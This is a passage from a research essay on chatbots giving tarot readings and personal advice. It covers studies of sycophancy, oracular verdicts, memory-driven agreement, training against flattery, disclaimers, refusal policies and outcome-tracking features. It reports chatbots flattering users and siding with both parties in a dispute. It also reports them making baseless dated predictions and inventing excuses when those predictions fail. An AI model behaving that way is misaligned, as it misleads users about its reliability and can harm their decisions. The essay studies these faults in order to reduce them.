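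The evidence about what causes the delusions is also incomplete. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a study by Moore and colleagues, who found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people whom chatbots had psychologically harmed. This is consistent with flattery feeding delusions, but a person who already has a delusion may also press a chatbot until it agrees, and Anthropic's figures suggest that pressing works. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow people from before the delusion began and compare their conversations with those of similar users who stayed well.

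Most people who ask a chatbot for a tarot reading are not at risk of anything like this. The severe cases matter here because they show the model continuing to agree with the user for weeks without an outside check, a pattern rarely visible in one evening's reading.

### Whether human diviners flatter their clients too

A diviner who depends on fees has good reason to please clients, and Kalanga diviners and professional tarot readers adapt their readings to them. Flattery is also common outside divination. Chandra and colleagues mention subordinates who tell powerful people only what they want to hear, and teenage friends who make each other more anxious by agreeing with every worry. If people have always had flattering advisers, a flattering chatbot may change very little.

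The objection is right that flattery works the same way whatever its source. In the second experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, agreement changed people's judgement equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. A diviner who always took the client's side would probably do as much harm in a reading as a chatbot does in a conversation.

It is weaker on how often flattery happens. Horton reported that most of the responses he knew of were unfavourable, which is hard to explain if diviners mainly set out to please. Bad news can also please. A man who already suspects his neighbour may be gratified to hear that the neighbour has bewitched him. Similarly, someone who has just quarrelled with their partner may like to hear that the partner is a manipulator. But many older methods also had a part the diviner could not control. A Zande operator, for example, could not make the bird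 live just because a client hoped it would.

Clients of human diviners also guard against being told what they want to hear, for example by withholding information. Chatbot users could do the same by leaving their hopes out of the question, but they rarely do. Consulting a diviner takes time and money, which limits how often a client can go back for a better answer.

No study has tested whether a chatbot flatters people more than a fortune-teller does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that models endorse people's actions more than humans do, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and newspaper advice columnists, who were not paid by the person asking. Researchers could send the same clients with the same questions to both a chatbot and a fortune-teller, have half the clients hint at the answer they want, and count how often each source gives that answer.

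## Changing how the model answers

A developer can change a model's answers by adding an instruction to each conversation or by training the model further. Researchers have shown that such changes can make models give fewer verdicts and flatter less. But researchers have hardly begun to test whether users then think or act differently, least of all after a wrong answer.

### Giving fewer verdicts

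Cheng and colleagues tried both methods on oracular responses, which give the user an interpretation, a decision or a script. Both methods act on the first step of the process, where the user asks for a verdict and gets one.

The instruction was a description of the user's goal, which the researchers added to each message. One version began, "The user wants to figure the matter out themselves". In another, the user wanted an answer as fast as possible, and in a third, lasting understanding and skill. The researchers tried these versions on three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and on four small open models, which anybody can download and modify.

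The researchers could do the extra training only on the open models. For each message that had received an oracular response, they had Gemini write a less oracular one. They then trained the models on 6,821 pairs of responses, always marking the new one as better. Preference training, which can make a model more agreeable, here rewarded it for leaving the judgement to the user.

Both methods significantly reduced oracular responses, by similar amounts. Models consistently gave fewer oracular responses when told that the user wanted to work the matter out. The "fast answer" instruction made such responses more common, and the instruction about learning made them slightly rarer in most models. Training worked much better on some models than on others. For a later test, the researchers sampled evenly from the cases where training had made the answer less oracular. Of the 1,980 ratings they collected,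 724 were for Llama 3.1 and only 166 were for Qwen3, which suggests that training succeeded about four times as often with Llama.

Gemini wrote the preferred answers and also graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini classifies as non-oracular. But Gemini's grades matched those of two human graders almost as well as the two humans' grades matched each other. The main test also used only messages whose original answer was oracular, so some answers would have improved by chance. But a random sample of 600 messages showed the same pattern.

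The exact instruction matters. Asking the models to infer the user's three most likely long-term goals before answering made no significant difference. When the researchers let each model choose among the three goals, the commercial models chose a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, and the open models at most 8%. A developer who wants fewer verdicts therefore can't just tell a model to consider what is good for the user. Users can try the more specific instruction themselves by adding a sentence or two to the question.

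The main drawback is that people like the answers less, at least at first. The researchers scored the answers with a reward model, a program trained to predict how highly people would rate them. The models that became least oracular also lost the most points. Part of the loss came from the trained models asking more clarifying questions, which the researchers wanted but the reward model scores as less helpful.

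Human raters had a milder preference in the same direction. The team showed 198 people pairs of answers, one oracular and one not. Raters who were asked only which answer they preferred chose the non-oracular one 46% of the time. Those who were asked to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation chose it 53.1% of the time. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but 53.1% is not distinguishable from an even split. This is weak support for non-oracular answers, because the second question practically describes one. The raters were also reading other people's questions, and someone with a real decision to make might choose differently.

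People with more experience of chatbots seem to want a mix of direct instructions and help in reaching their own conclusions. Of the 52 Americans who donated their chat histories, 24 wanted an equal balance, 22 leaned towards help, and 6 leaned towards instructions. They answered after seeing an analysis of their own messages, which had made some of them uncomfortable.

Sometimes the model should also give a verdict. A person with chest pain who asks whether to go to hospital should be told yes, and a list of considerations could do harm. Cheng and colleagues don't try to settle which questions people may reasonably hand over to a model.

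They also did not measure whether people who get less oracular answers ask for fewer verdicts or make better decisions. The change probably does little to help anyone notice a wrong answer, because a list of reasons why people go quiet can hardly turn out to be false, whereas a claim like "He is angry" can.

### Training against flattery

A model can flatter a user in its first answer or when the user objects or offers an excuse. Anthropic aimed its training largely at the second case. It concentrated on relationship advice, which produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Users also pushed back more often on relationship advice, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas.

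The researchers identified ways users pressure Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They built artificial scenarios around these patterns and had Claude write two answers to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the answers followed the company's written principles.

Claude Opus 4.7, which had this training, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and the rate also fell for guidance as a whole. The test used real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user. The new model had to continue from those replies as if it had written them, which made it harder to change course. But choosing conversations where older models had failed makes any newer model look better, because some of those failures were due to chance. The versions also differed in many other ways, and Anthropic does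 not claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new training.

One of Anthropic's examples resembles a personality reading. A user who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked the model to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer, while Claude Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information. A model asked what an absent person feels usually has too little information as well, and the honest answer is to say so.

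*From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that Wei and colleagues reduced a model's tendency to echo users' opinions by training it on artificial examples. In tests with SYCON Bench, adopting a third-person perspective reduced conformity in some settings. Both methods require few resources, but neither result concerns personal readings.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) describes a more direct method, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers found directions in these numbers associated with sycophancy and shifted the numbers along them. Shifting them while the model processed the question closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour on 300 questions. Shifting them while it generated the answer closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%. The combined effect is nearly the sum of the two, so their effects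 seem to be mostly separate. The method requires access to a model's internals, which ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

### Why contradiction is no sure remedy

A model made to disagree, so that it doesn't mislead people by agreeing with them, can still give a verdict, such as "you were wrong to end it". In the three-week trial of agreeable and challenging chatbots, people asked both for verdicts about equally often.

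Routine disagreement is also no more informative than routine agreement. Take again the woman who thinks there is a 60% chance that her former partner will call. Suppose her adviser contradicts her hope 80% of the time whatever the facts, and gives an independent opinion, of the same quality as before, in the other 20%. It will say no with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if he is going to call, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 if he isn't. After one no, her odds should be

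$$1.5 \times \frac{0.86}{0.94} \approx 1.37$$

which is a probability of 0.58. The same no from an independent adviser would lower her estimate to 0.39. If she mistakes the contrarian for an independent adviser, she will give up hope for no good reason.

Training against flattery can also make a model stubborn (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026). Suppose a model advises a user against resigning because they have no other job. It should change its advice if the user replies "I have a written offer from another firm", because its main reason no longer holds, but not if the user replies "I really think I should go", which adds nothing relevant.

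A grader that rewards a model for holding its position could penalize it for correctly changing its answer after the second reply. Anthropic's grader avoids this problem only if it distinguishes insistence from evidence. Developers could test for this by giving a model the same objection with and without a new fact. A good model would change its answer only when the objection includes the fact.

### Doubts, questions and a test set in advance

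A model can also state how unsure it is, which should affect how much the user trusts the first answer. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that models tend not to express uncertainty, which makes people rely on them more. This research doesn't show that adding doubt to a personal reading would reduce belief in it by the right amount, and stating doubt also has a less obvious drawback.

Suppose a user is 90% sure that a model's stated probabilities are accurate, and otherwise thinks its answers are no better than a coin toss. If the model gives a 90% chance of a phone call and none comes, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the user's trust should fall to 0.64. If the model gave only a 60% chance, the ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and trust should fall only to 0.88. Even after ten such predictions with five right, which is what a coin would be expected to achieve, trust would still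 be 0.88:

$$9 \times \left(\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.5}\right)^5 \approx 7.3, \qquad \frac{7.3}{8.3} \approx 0.88$$

An oracle that hedges every answer is hard to prove wrong. Honest uncertainty is still better than false confidence, but users can check it only by recording the outcomes of many predictions. Words such as "may" and "could" are worse than a numerical probability because no record of outcomes could show them to be wrong.

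A model can also ask clarifying questions before it answers. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that models rarely ask them where a person would. When a question leaves something out, a model tends to assume the missing detail and commit to an answer. Asking "how long would your savings last?" before advising someone to resign would improve the advice.

Asking the user questions could do harm in a tarot reading, because every detail they add helps the model fit the reading to them. A model could limit the harm by asking for facts that bear on a decision and not asking what the user hopes to hear.

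The model could also state in advance what would show that its answer was wrong. This would affect the later steps, when a user has to recognise a wrong answer and decide what to blame. The idea follows from the earlier analysis of excuses, where a reason for failure was more credible if people had stated it beforehand. None of the studies of AI fortune-telling tested this idea.

A test of this kind suits advice that rests on checkable reasons, but not a question like "was I wrong to end it?" It could also make an unfounded prediction worse. The date and place ChatGPT gave Micky Small made its failure obvious, but she also went to the beach because of them. A model with no basis for a prediction shouldn't make one just so the user can check it.

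### Three ways to answer a tarot request

Some users openly ask for divination. One might ask a model to draw a card and say whether an ex will come back. The developer has three main options for handling such requests.

| Policy | Possible reply | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I don't give tarot readings." | The model supplies no reading to believe | It also turns away people who want to study, play or reflect |
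| Answer inside the practice | "This is the Six of Cups, which tarot readers link with nostalgia and old ties." | The answer is accurate about tarot and respects the request | A believer may take it as a forecast |
| Answer and deny predictive power | The same reply, followed by "A card can't show what he will do." | The user knows what the model is and isn't claiming | It tells many people what they already know, and others may ignore it |

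Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, favours the second policy for simple cases. Its example is a user who asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that Claude is describing a practice. The user can still ask whether tarot predicts anything. Claude should take more care where harm is possible, as with alternative medicine.

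The argument is convincing for the meaning of a card, which anyone can look up in a book on tarot. It is weaker for "will he come back?", because that question is about a real person. A hobbyist will understand that the answer holds only within the game, but the context may not make this clear to someone who thinks the model can sense the ex's feelings.

Other parts of the constitution favour plainer speech. Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", should not convey more confidence than it has, and should encourage people to think for themselves. Companies that build products on Claude may give it another name and personality, so an astrology app could present it as an astrologer. But they are not allowed to make it give false information that could deceive users. Whether a confident horoscope breaks this rule depends on what the app's users believe, which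 the company may not know.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

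These two values can conflict when someone asks for a tarot reading. Someone who wants a verdict from the cards is pursuing what matters to them, but a verdict may not strengthen their ability to choose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, considers the new rules much like the old ones. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A person who wants to resign because of a tarot card would be a more useful example.

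Company rules also describe how models are meant to behave, and models may not follow them. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the models then in use did not yet fully reflect it.

### What refusal would achieve

Refusal is the surest way to stop a model from giving a reading, but people can get one in other ways. Li and colleagues describe how Xiaohongshu users get round the site's filters by writing *xuanxue*, though this is only indirect evidence about refusals, because the filters apply to posts and not to a model's answers. Ling and colleagues observed users making slight changes to a query until the result satisfied them. These users would probably treat a refusal the same way, for example by asking for a story about a fortune-teller who reads their chart.

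If one model refuses a request, the user can also go to a specialised app. Li and colleagues cite figures of over 40 million registered users and about 2.6 million monthly active users for one such app, Cece. It sells an "AI Virtual Counselor" as mental health support, but in their view the product works as an always-available fortune-teller. People could end up worse off if a cautious general model sends them to a product like that.

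Measures far stronger than a chatbot's refusal have failed to end divination. From the early twentieth century, Chinese reformers and later the socialist state condemned it as "feudal superstition", and the authorities regulated and suppressed it. Li and colleagues recount how it survived in almanacs, household rituals and overseas communities, and revived after the economic reforms.

The case for refusal is stronger when the model refuses only some requests. Human diviners turn down some requests on ethical grounds, and Ling and colleagues worry that AI tools lack this discretion. A model could explain tarot cards but decline to use a birth chart to advise someone on whether to stop taking their medication. Users would also have less reason to look for ways around its refusals, because it would answer most of their requests.

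### Disclaimers and respect for belief

A user who sees a disclaimer still gets the reading, so the disclaimer acts on their trust in the source. No published study seems to have tested whether a statement such as "tarot has no predictive power" changes how much people believe a chatbot's reading, or what they do about it. Researchers could easily test this by giving people the same reading with and without the statement, and asking about their expectations before and after.

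The closest evidence is discouraging. Knowing that a reply came from an AI did not protect people in the experiments on quarrels, and noticing flattery did not always stop Chinese users from acting on a reading. Neither group was told that the method doesn't work, so saying so plainly may do better.

A disclaimer might help belief in the oracle survive. If every reading is labeled "for entertainment only", a user can dismiss a wrong prediction as part of the game and still marvel at a correct one. The model could counter this by repeating its doubt when the user reports a success, for example by saying "I'm glad he called, but the card had nothing to do with it." That is blunter than most companies would like, but it comes at the moment when belief grows.

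Many users need no such correction. Ling and colleagues point to research on people who know that a program produces the reading and choose to play along because they find comfort or meaning in it. A tarot reader who uses ChatGPT to find journal topics is not making a mistake that a disclaimer could fix. If the model adds a warning to every card, these users may stop reading the warnings, including the important ones.

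Religion makes a general rule even harder to set. A company that attaches a warning to Bazi fortune-telling but not to prayer is judging which traditions deserve respect, and in China, officials have campaigned against practices they called "superstition". The company could avoid this by attaching the same warning to every religious claim, but a Muslim who asks how to perform a prayer isn't asking whether God exists. Answering within the tradition is the better default here, as long as the answer describes the tradition accurately.

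The model can be respectful without endorsing a prediction, though, and even a playful reading can affect someone's mood. The most defensible policy is probably to answer on the practice's own terms by default, and to state the limits plainly, once, when the user sincerely asks whether it works or is about to take a serious risk because of it. The model has to recognise such moments, and nobody has measured how well models do that with tarot or astrology.

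### One question about a job, answered in two ways

An invented case shows how these changes fit together. In January, an accountant tells a chatbot that her firm has passed her over for promotion twice and that she has four months of savings. She asks whether she should resign now.

An oracular reply would be: "Yes. You've outgrown this firm, and if you leave now you'll have a better offer by the end of March." This decides for her and flatters her based on one side of the story. It also makes a prediction the model has no basis for. She would probably like it more than a careful answer.

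A non-oracular reply would be: "Your savings would cover four months, so much depends on how long a search would take. You could get some idea before you resign by sending ten applications. If none has led to an interview after six weeks, I'd take that as a sign that a search could outlast your savings. What would have to change for you to want to stay?" This gives her a way to learn about the likely length of a search, which neither she nor the model knows yet, and it states in advance what result would count against leaving now.

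The test is informative as well as easy to apply. Suppose each application has a 20% chance of an interview if demand for her skills is good, and a 5% chance if it is poor. The probability of getting no interviews from ten applications is then

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Getting no interviews from ten applications would be about 5.6 times as probable if demand is poor. If she reported that result and the model told her ten applications were too few to mean anything, it would be explaining away the result of its own test.

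Suppose she got the oracular reply and resigned. On April 2 she writes that no offer has come, and wonders whether she applied to the wrong firms. A bad reply would be: "That makes sense. Those firms were slow to hire this spring, but things should open up in May." This accepts her excuse without checking it, adds another, and moves the predicted date to May. She now has less money but trusts the model as much as before.

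A good reply would be: "I was wrong when I told you that you'd have an offer by the end of March. I had no information about hiring in your field. Even if you applied to the wrong firms, I had no basis for that prediction, and I have none for a new date. How many applications have led to an interview, and how long will your savings last now?"

This reply treats the prediction as wrong and her explanation as possible but unproven. It gives her a reason to discount the model's next prediction as well as the last one. It ends with questions about facts she can look up.

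The model can be kind without inventing an excuse. Anthropic's constitution discusses a similar case, in which someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were. If the accountant asks whether she was foolish to resign, the model can tell her that she couldn't have known in January how the search would go. It should add that its own confident answer was part of the problem.

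Even after the good reply, the accountant, like the people who heard the chatbot Drew correct itself, might be impressed by the model's candour and trust its next prediction more, although admitting one mistake doesn't make its forecasts more accurate. The model can also give this reply only if it has access to its January answer. If she opens a new chat and mentions only that she has no job, the model can't tell that its earlier prediction was wrong.

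## Changing the product around the model

An app can store a prediction that the model can no longer access. If the accountant's app had saved the model's January prediction that she would get an offer by the end of March, it could have prompted her on April 1, in any chat she opened, to say whether one had come. Features like this change what happens before or after the model's reply, but not the reply itself.

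| Feature | Step it should interrupt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome record | The user forgets the misses | Tested only on other tasks |
| Several answers at once | The user takes one chance answer as the verdict | Tested on personal questions, but with only four people |
| Count of repeated questions | The user stops at the first pleasing answer | Tested only in a related form, the usage report |
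| Reversed question | The answer follows the user's framing | Tested on models judging personal disputes, not on users' reactions |
| Limits on memory | The model learns what the user wants to hear | Tested on models giving personal advice, not on users' reactions |
| Usage report | The user asks for verdicts without noticing | Tested on personal questions, for intentions only |
| User's own view first, or a delay | The user adopts an answer without thinking | Tested only on other tasks |
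| Break reminder | A long session goes on without an outside check | Tested only on other tasks |

### Writing the predictions down

To keep an outcome record, the app would save each prediction with a date and a probability, ask the user after that date what happened, and then show the hits and misses together.

Memory is a poor substitute for such a record. Watt, Ashley and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences*, had 85 people, mostly students, read a diary of someone's dreams and daily life. Later events confirmed four of the eight dreams and contradicted the other four. Readers afterwards recalled an average of 2.09 confirmed dreams and 0.86 contradicted ones, so 71% of the dreams they remembered were confirmed. Believers in the paranormal showed no more of this bias than sceptics.

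Successful predictions can look much rarer when people write them down before the event. Watt and colleagues describe a 1933 study in which people recorded their dreams on waking and mailed them to a researcher named Besterman, who later compared them with events. In his first series, only 2 of 265 dreams looked even moderately like predictions. Yet in surveys, about a third of people say they have had an experience of foreseeing the future.

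Whether a prediction has a date also matters. In four experiments, Madey and Gilovich (1993) found that people remembered confirming information better when an expectation had no set time (*Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*).

Suppose a user's app has saved these ten predictions. The last column is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

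| Prediction | Date | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ex will text | March 7 | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| Her landlord will renew the lease | March 10 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| She will get a job interview | March 14 | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| She will pass her driving test | March 20 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Her sister will apologise | March 31 | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| A refund will arrive | April 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
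| Her ex will text after all | April 10 | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| She will get a job offer | April 15 | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| Her lost ring will turn up | April 20 | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| A friend will accept her invitation | May 1 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |

The full score is four hits out of ten. If she remembered hits and misses at the rates in the diary experiment, she would recall about two of the hits and one of the misses, and would think the chatbot was right two times out of three. Its reputation could improve further if she then told her friends more about the hits than the misses.

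The average of the last column is the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities:

$$\frac{3(0.81)+3(0.49)+4(0.04)}{10} = 0.406$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who knows nothing about the events can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time. The chatbot did worse than that. It gave the events an average probability of 80%, but only 40% of them happened. If its probabilities had been accurate and the events independent, six or more of the ten events would fail to happen in only about one in 190 such sets. Ten predictions can therefore reveal gross overconfidence, but they are far too few to distinguish slight skill from chance.

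The Brier score also deals with the oracle that hedges every answer. If an event has a true probability $p$ and the oracle states $f$, its expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The expected score is lowest when $f=p$, so the oracle does best by reporting the probability it actually assigns. An oracle that gives 60% for every question will rarely look badly wrong, but it can't score well either, because its best score on any question is 0.16, which it gets when the event happens.

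Predictions can score well and be useless. Suppose the man in the couple who asked DeepSeek about traffic fines gets a fine one day in fifty. The couple could get a Brier score of about 0.02 by predicting "no fine" with 98% confidence every day. The app should therefore show how a simple guess would have scored on the same questions.

Research on forecasting suggests that a summary of the results matters as much as the individual results. Benson and Önkal (1992) had people give probabilities for football games. Telling them the results did little to improve their forecasts, but showing them how their stated probabilities compared with how often the events happened improved their calibration. These people were correcting their own forecasts, though, which is a different task from using a record to lower one's trust in a chatbot's answers.

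A treatment for anxiety comes closer to personal questions. Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman's *Exposing Worry's Deceit* followed 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder who recorded their worries in an outcome journal. According to the news site Inverse, 91.4% of the worries did not come true. That figure alone doesn't show that keeping the journal relieved anyone's anxiety.

*Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* presents a similar form. Clients describe the outcome they fear as a film director would stage it, which makes it concrete enough to check. They also record each worry only once until they know how it turned out. An app with the same rule would count five readings about one phone call as one prediction.

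Moral and spiritual answers can't be scored, because they have no outcome to record. The app should mark them as unscored, because a good record on predictions about driving tests might otherwise make a reading about karma seem more credible. It should also show how many predictions the user never followed up, because misses could otherwise be hidden among them.

### Asking again, and asking the other way round

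Some users already test a chatbot by repeating a question. An app could do this for them by asking the question in several separate chats and showing the answers together. There is little evidence on this, since only four people in the experiment by Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman had a personal question.

Repeating a question also does little to expose a consistent bias. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* put the same disputes to chat apps three times in fresh conversations. In 91.4% of cases, the app sided with both parties either all three times or none.

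A count of repeated questions would target people who stop when they like the answer. Take the oracle that says "yes" 80% of the time if a former partner is going to call and 40% of the time if he isn't. A woman who starts out 60% sure gets "no", "no" and then "yes". If she considers only the last answer, she will be 75% sure. But the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.22$$

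which should leave her only 25% sure. A line above the third answer saying "You have asked this three times: no, no, yes" would give her what she needs to see this.

Reversing the question can expose an echo, much as the Azande could detect poison that was too strong by testing a second bird. The adviser in the earlier example echoes the hope in the question 80% of the time and otherwise gives an independent opinion that is right 70% of the time. The woman asks "He'll call, won't he?" and, in a fresh chat, "He won't call, will he?" If the adviser echoes the wording each time, it tells her first that he will call and then that he won't.

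Such contradictions occur about 82% of the time, whether or not he is going to call. Their likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so she should stay at 60%. If both answers mean that he will call, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.14}{0.86 \times 0.06} \approx 2.55$$

and she should be 79% sure. Two matching answers are therefore slightly better evidence than a single yes from an adviser who never knew what she hoped. This assumes that the chats are independent and that the adviser echoes fears as readily as hopes.

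The equivalent for a quarrel is to tell the story from the other side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* did this with 1,000 disputes. In one, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The model tells both of them that they did nothing wrong.

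DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of disputes through its programming interface, but in 43% in its chat app. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in its app than through its programming interface. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a 2026 course project, Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, cleared both parties less often.

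These rates may overstate flattery a little. The models in the larger study could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault, so a model that blamed nobody would seem to side with whoever was narrating. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that verdicts changed with the narrator's point of view although the conflict stayed the same, and that "no one at fault" was the least stable verdict across the study's various changes. A contradiction may therefore mean that the case is close, but either way the user has learned not to rely on the verdict.

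An app could write the reversed version itself and show both verdicts side by side. None of these studies tried that with users. The reversed story would still contain only the facts the user chose to give, so it could leave out, for example, that the mother had left money for pizza.

### What the app remembers about the user

Some clients withhold information from human diviners. Users can't easily do this with a chatbot that has a memory, because the memory may already include whom they miss and what they believe.

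Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured the effect with real conversations. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the asker to be at fault. They compared the models' answers when given no background, a student's full conversations, or a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

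| Model | Sided with the user, no background | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

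For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile may matter more than the information in the profile. If so, a company could keep the memory and change the instruction.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) point to memory systems as another cause. They generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken belief, then tested whether models adopted that belief later. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. With three commercial memory systems, which save short notes and retrieve them later, the rates were 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%.

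The notes tended to keep the user's claims and omit the model's objections. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate for the worst system fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, because the notes then included the retraction. Two simple changes, saving the assistant's side of the conversation and summarising the whole history, also reduced the problem substantially.

The same thing could happen with a failed prediction. A memory that stores "the user believes her ex will come back" and omits "he did not text by March 7" will make the next reading worse. Storing both would let the model take its wrong prediction into account. Bensal and colleagues found that accurate memories could also correct models. When a simulated user had been right about a moral dilemma, stored notes turned 72% to 87% of the models' initially wrong answers into right ones.

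Length alone is probably not the main cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. A profile matching the user, placed just before the message, raised undue agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A long, unrelated conversation about science and programming lowered the rate by 1.45 points. But Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations made Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro more agreeable, so some models may react to length as well.

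An app could therefore withhold the profile when someone asks for a judgement, but that would remove the accountant's four months of savings, which should affect the advice she gets, along with her wish to hear "resign", which should not. *PersistBench* (2026) and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) now test whether models can make this sort of distinction between memories. The distinction is harder to draw for tarot and birth charts, because a reading that ignores the user's life may seem pointless to them.

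### Showing people how they ask

The 52 people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues received a report on how they had used the chatbot. It showed how often they had asked the chatbot what to think or do, how often they had asked for help working things out, and how the mix had changed over time, with examples from their own messages.

Before seeing the report, only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the role in which they used AI most. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent uses, they had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles.

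In their written reactions, 67% expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Asked what one change they would make, 19 people said they would use AI less as an oracle. Sixteen of them wanted to change how they made decisions, for instance by trusting their instincts more, and three wanted to change how they wrote to the chatbot. Seven others wanted to use AI more.

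The study by Cheng and colleagues is good evidence that people don't know how often they ask for verdicts, but weak evidence that telling them changes anything. It did not measure what anyone did afterwards, and people who have just seen an unflattering chart can easily name a change when a researcher asks for one, whether or not they will make it. The study also had no group that reflected on its AI use without a report.

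The report also doesn't show whether the verdicts were any good. A user could learn that she asks for 200 verdicts a year and still believe that most were right. A record of outcomes would show how many of the checkable ones were.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a product so that people have to think before they can accept its answer, for example by making them commit to a view first. Cheng and colleagues mention added friction as a direction worth exploring and cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

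In that experiment, 199 people chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, compared with simply showing them the advice and an explanation. People still followed some wrong advice, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

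The carbohydrate in a meal can be measured, so the result may not apply to questions like "Should I leave him?" But another reason to try it with personal questions is that if a user records that she is 60% sure her ex will call, then 90% sure after a reading, the app can show her the change and ask what she learned in between.

The app would have to hide the user's first estimate from the model. Otherwise, a feature meant to protect her judgement would make the model more likely to repeat that estimate back to her.

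In oracle-style use, a delay would also make it harder for users to keep asking until they get an answer they like. A chatbot could make them wait until the next day for a second reading on the same question, although they could still switch to another chatbot.

Break reminders interrupt long sessions. The best evidence comes from gambling, where Bjørseth and colleagues (2021) found in a meta-analysis that pop-up messages had moderate effects on gamblers' thoughts and behaviour. Gamblers stop losing money when they stop playing, but someone who takes a break after a reading still has the reading, so a reminder could shorten the session without changing the belief.

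### Who would want to build this

A company that sells reassurance has little reason to show its customers a list of failed predictions. In the test of less oracular replies, people slightly preferred the oracular ones, and the forcing designs that worked best were the least popular.

The demand for agreement is less uniform than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three large collections of human judgements about chatbot answers and found that, in all three, the preferred answer was most often just as agreeable as the alternative. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer to a mistaken claim about morals or relationships was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 points. In a collection that sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, the less agreeable answer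 was preferred more often, by 2.3 points. A company that learns from its customers' instant reactions is closer to Chatbot Arena.

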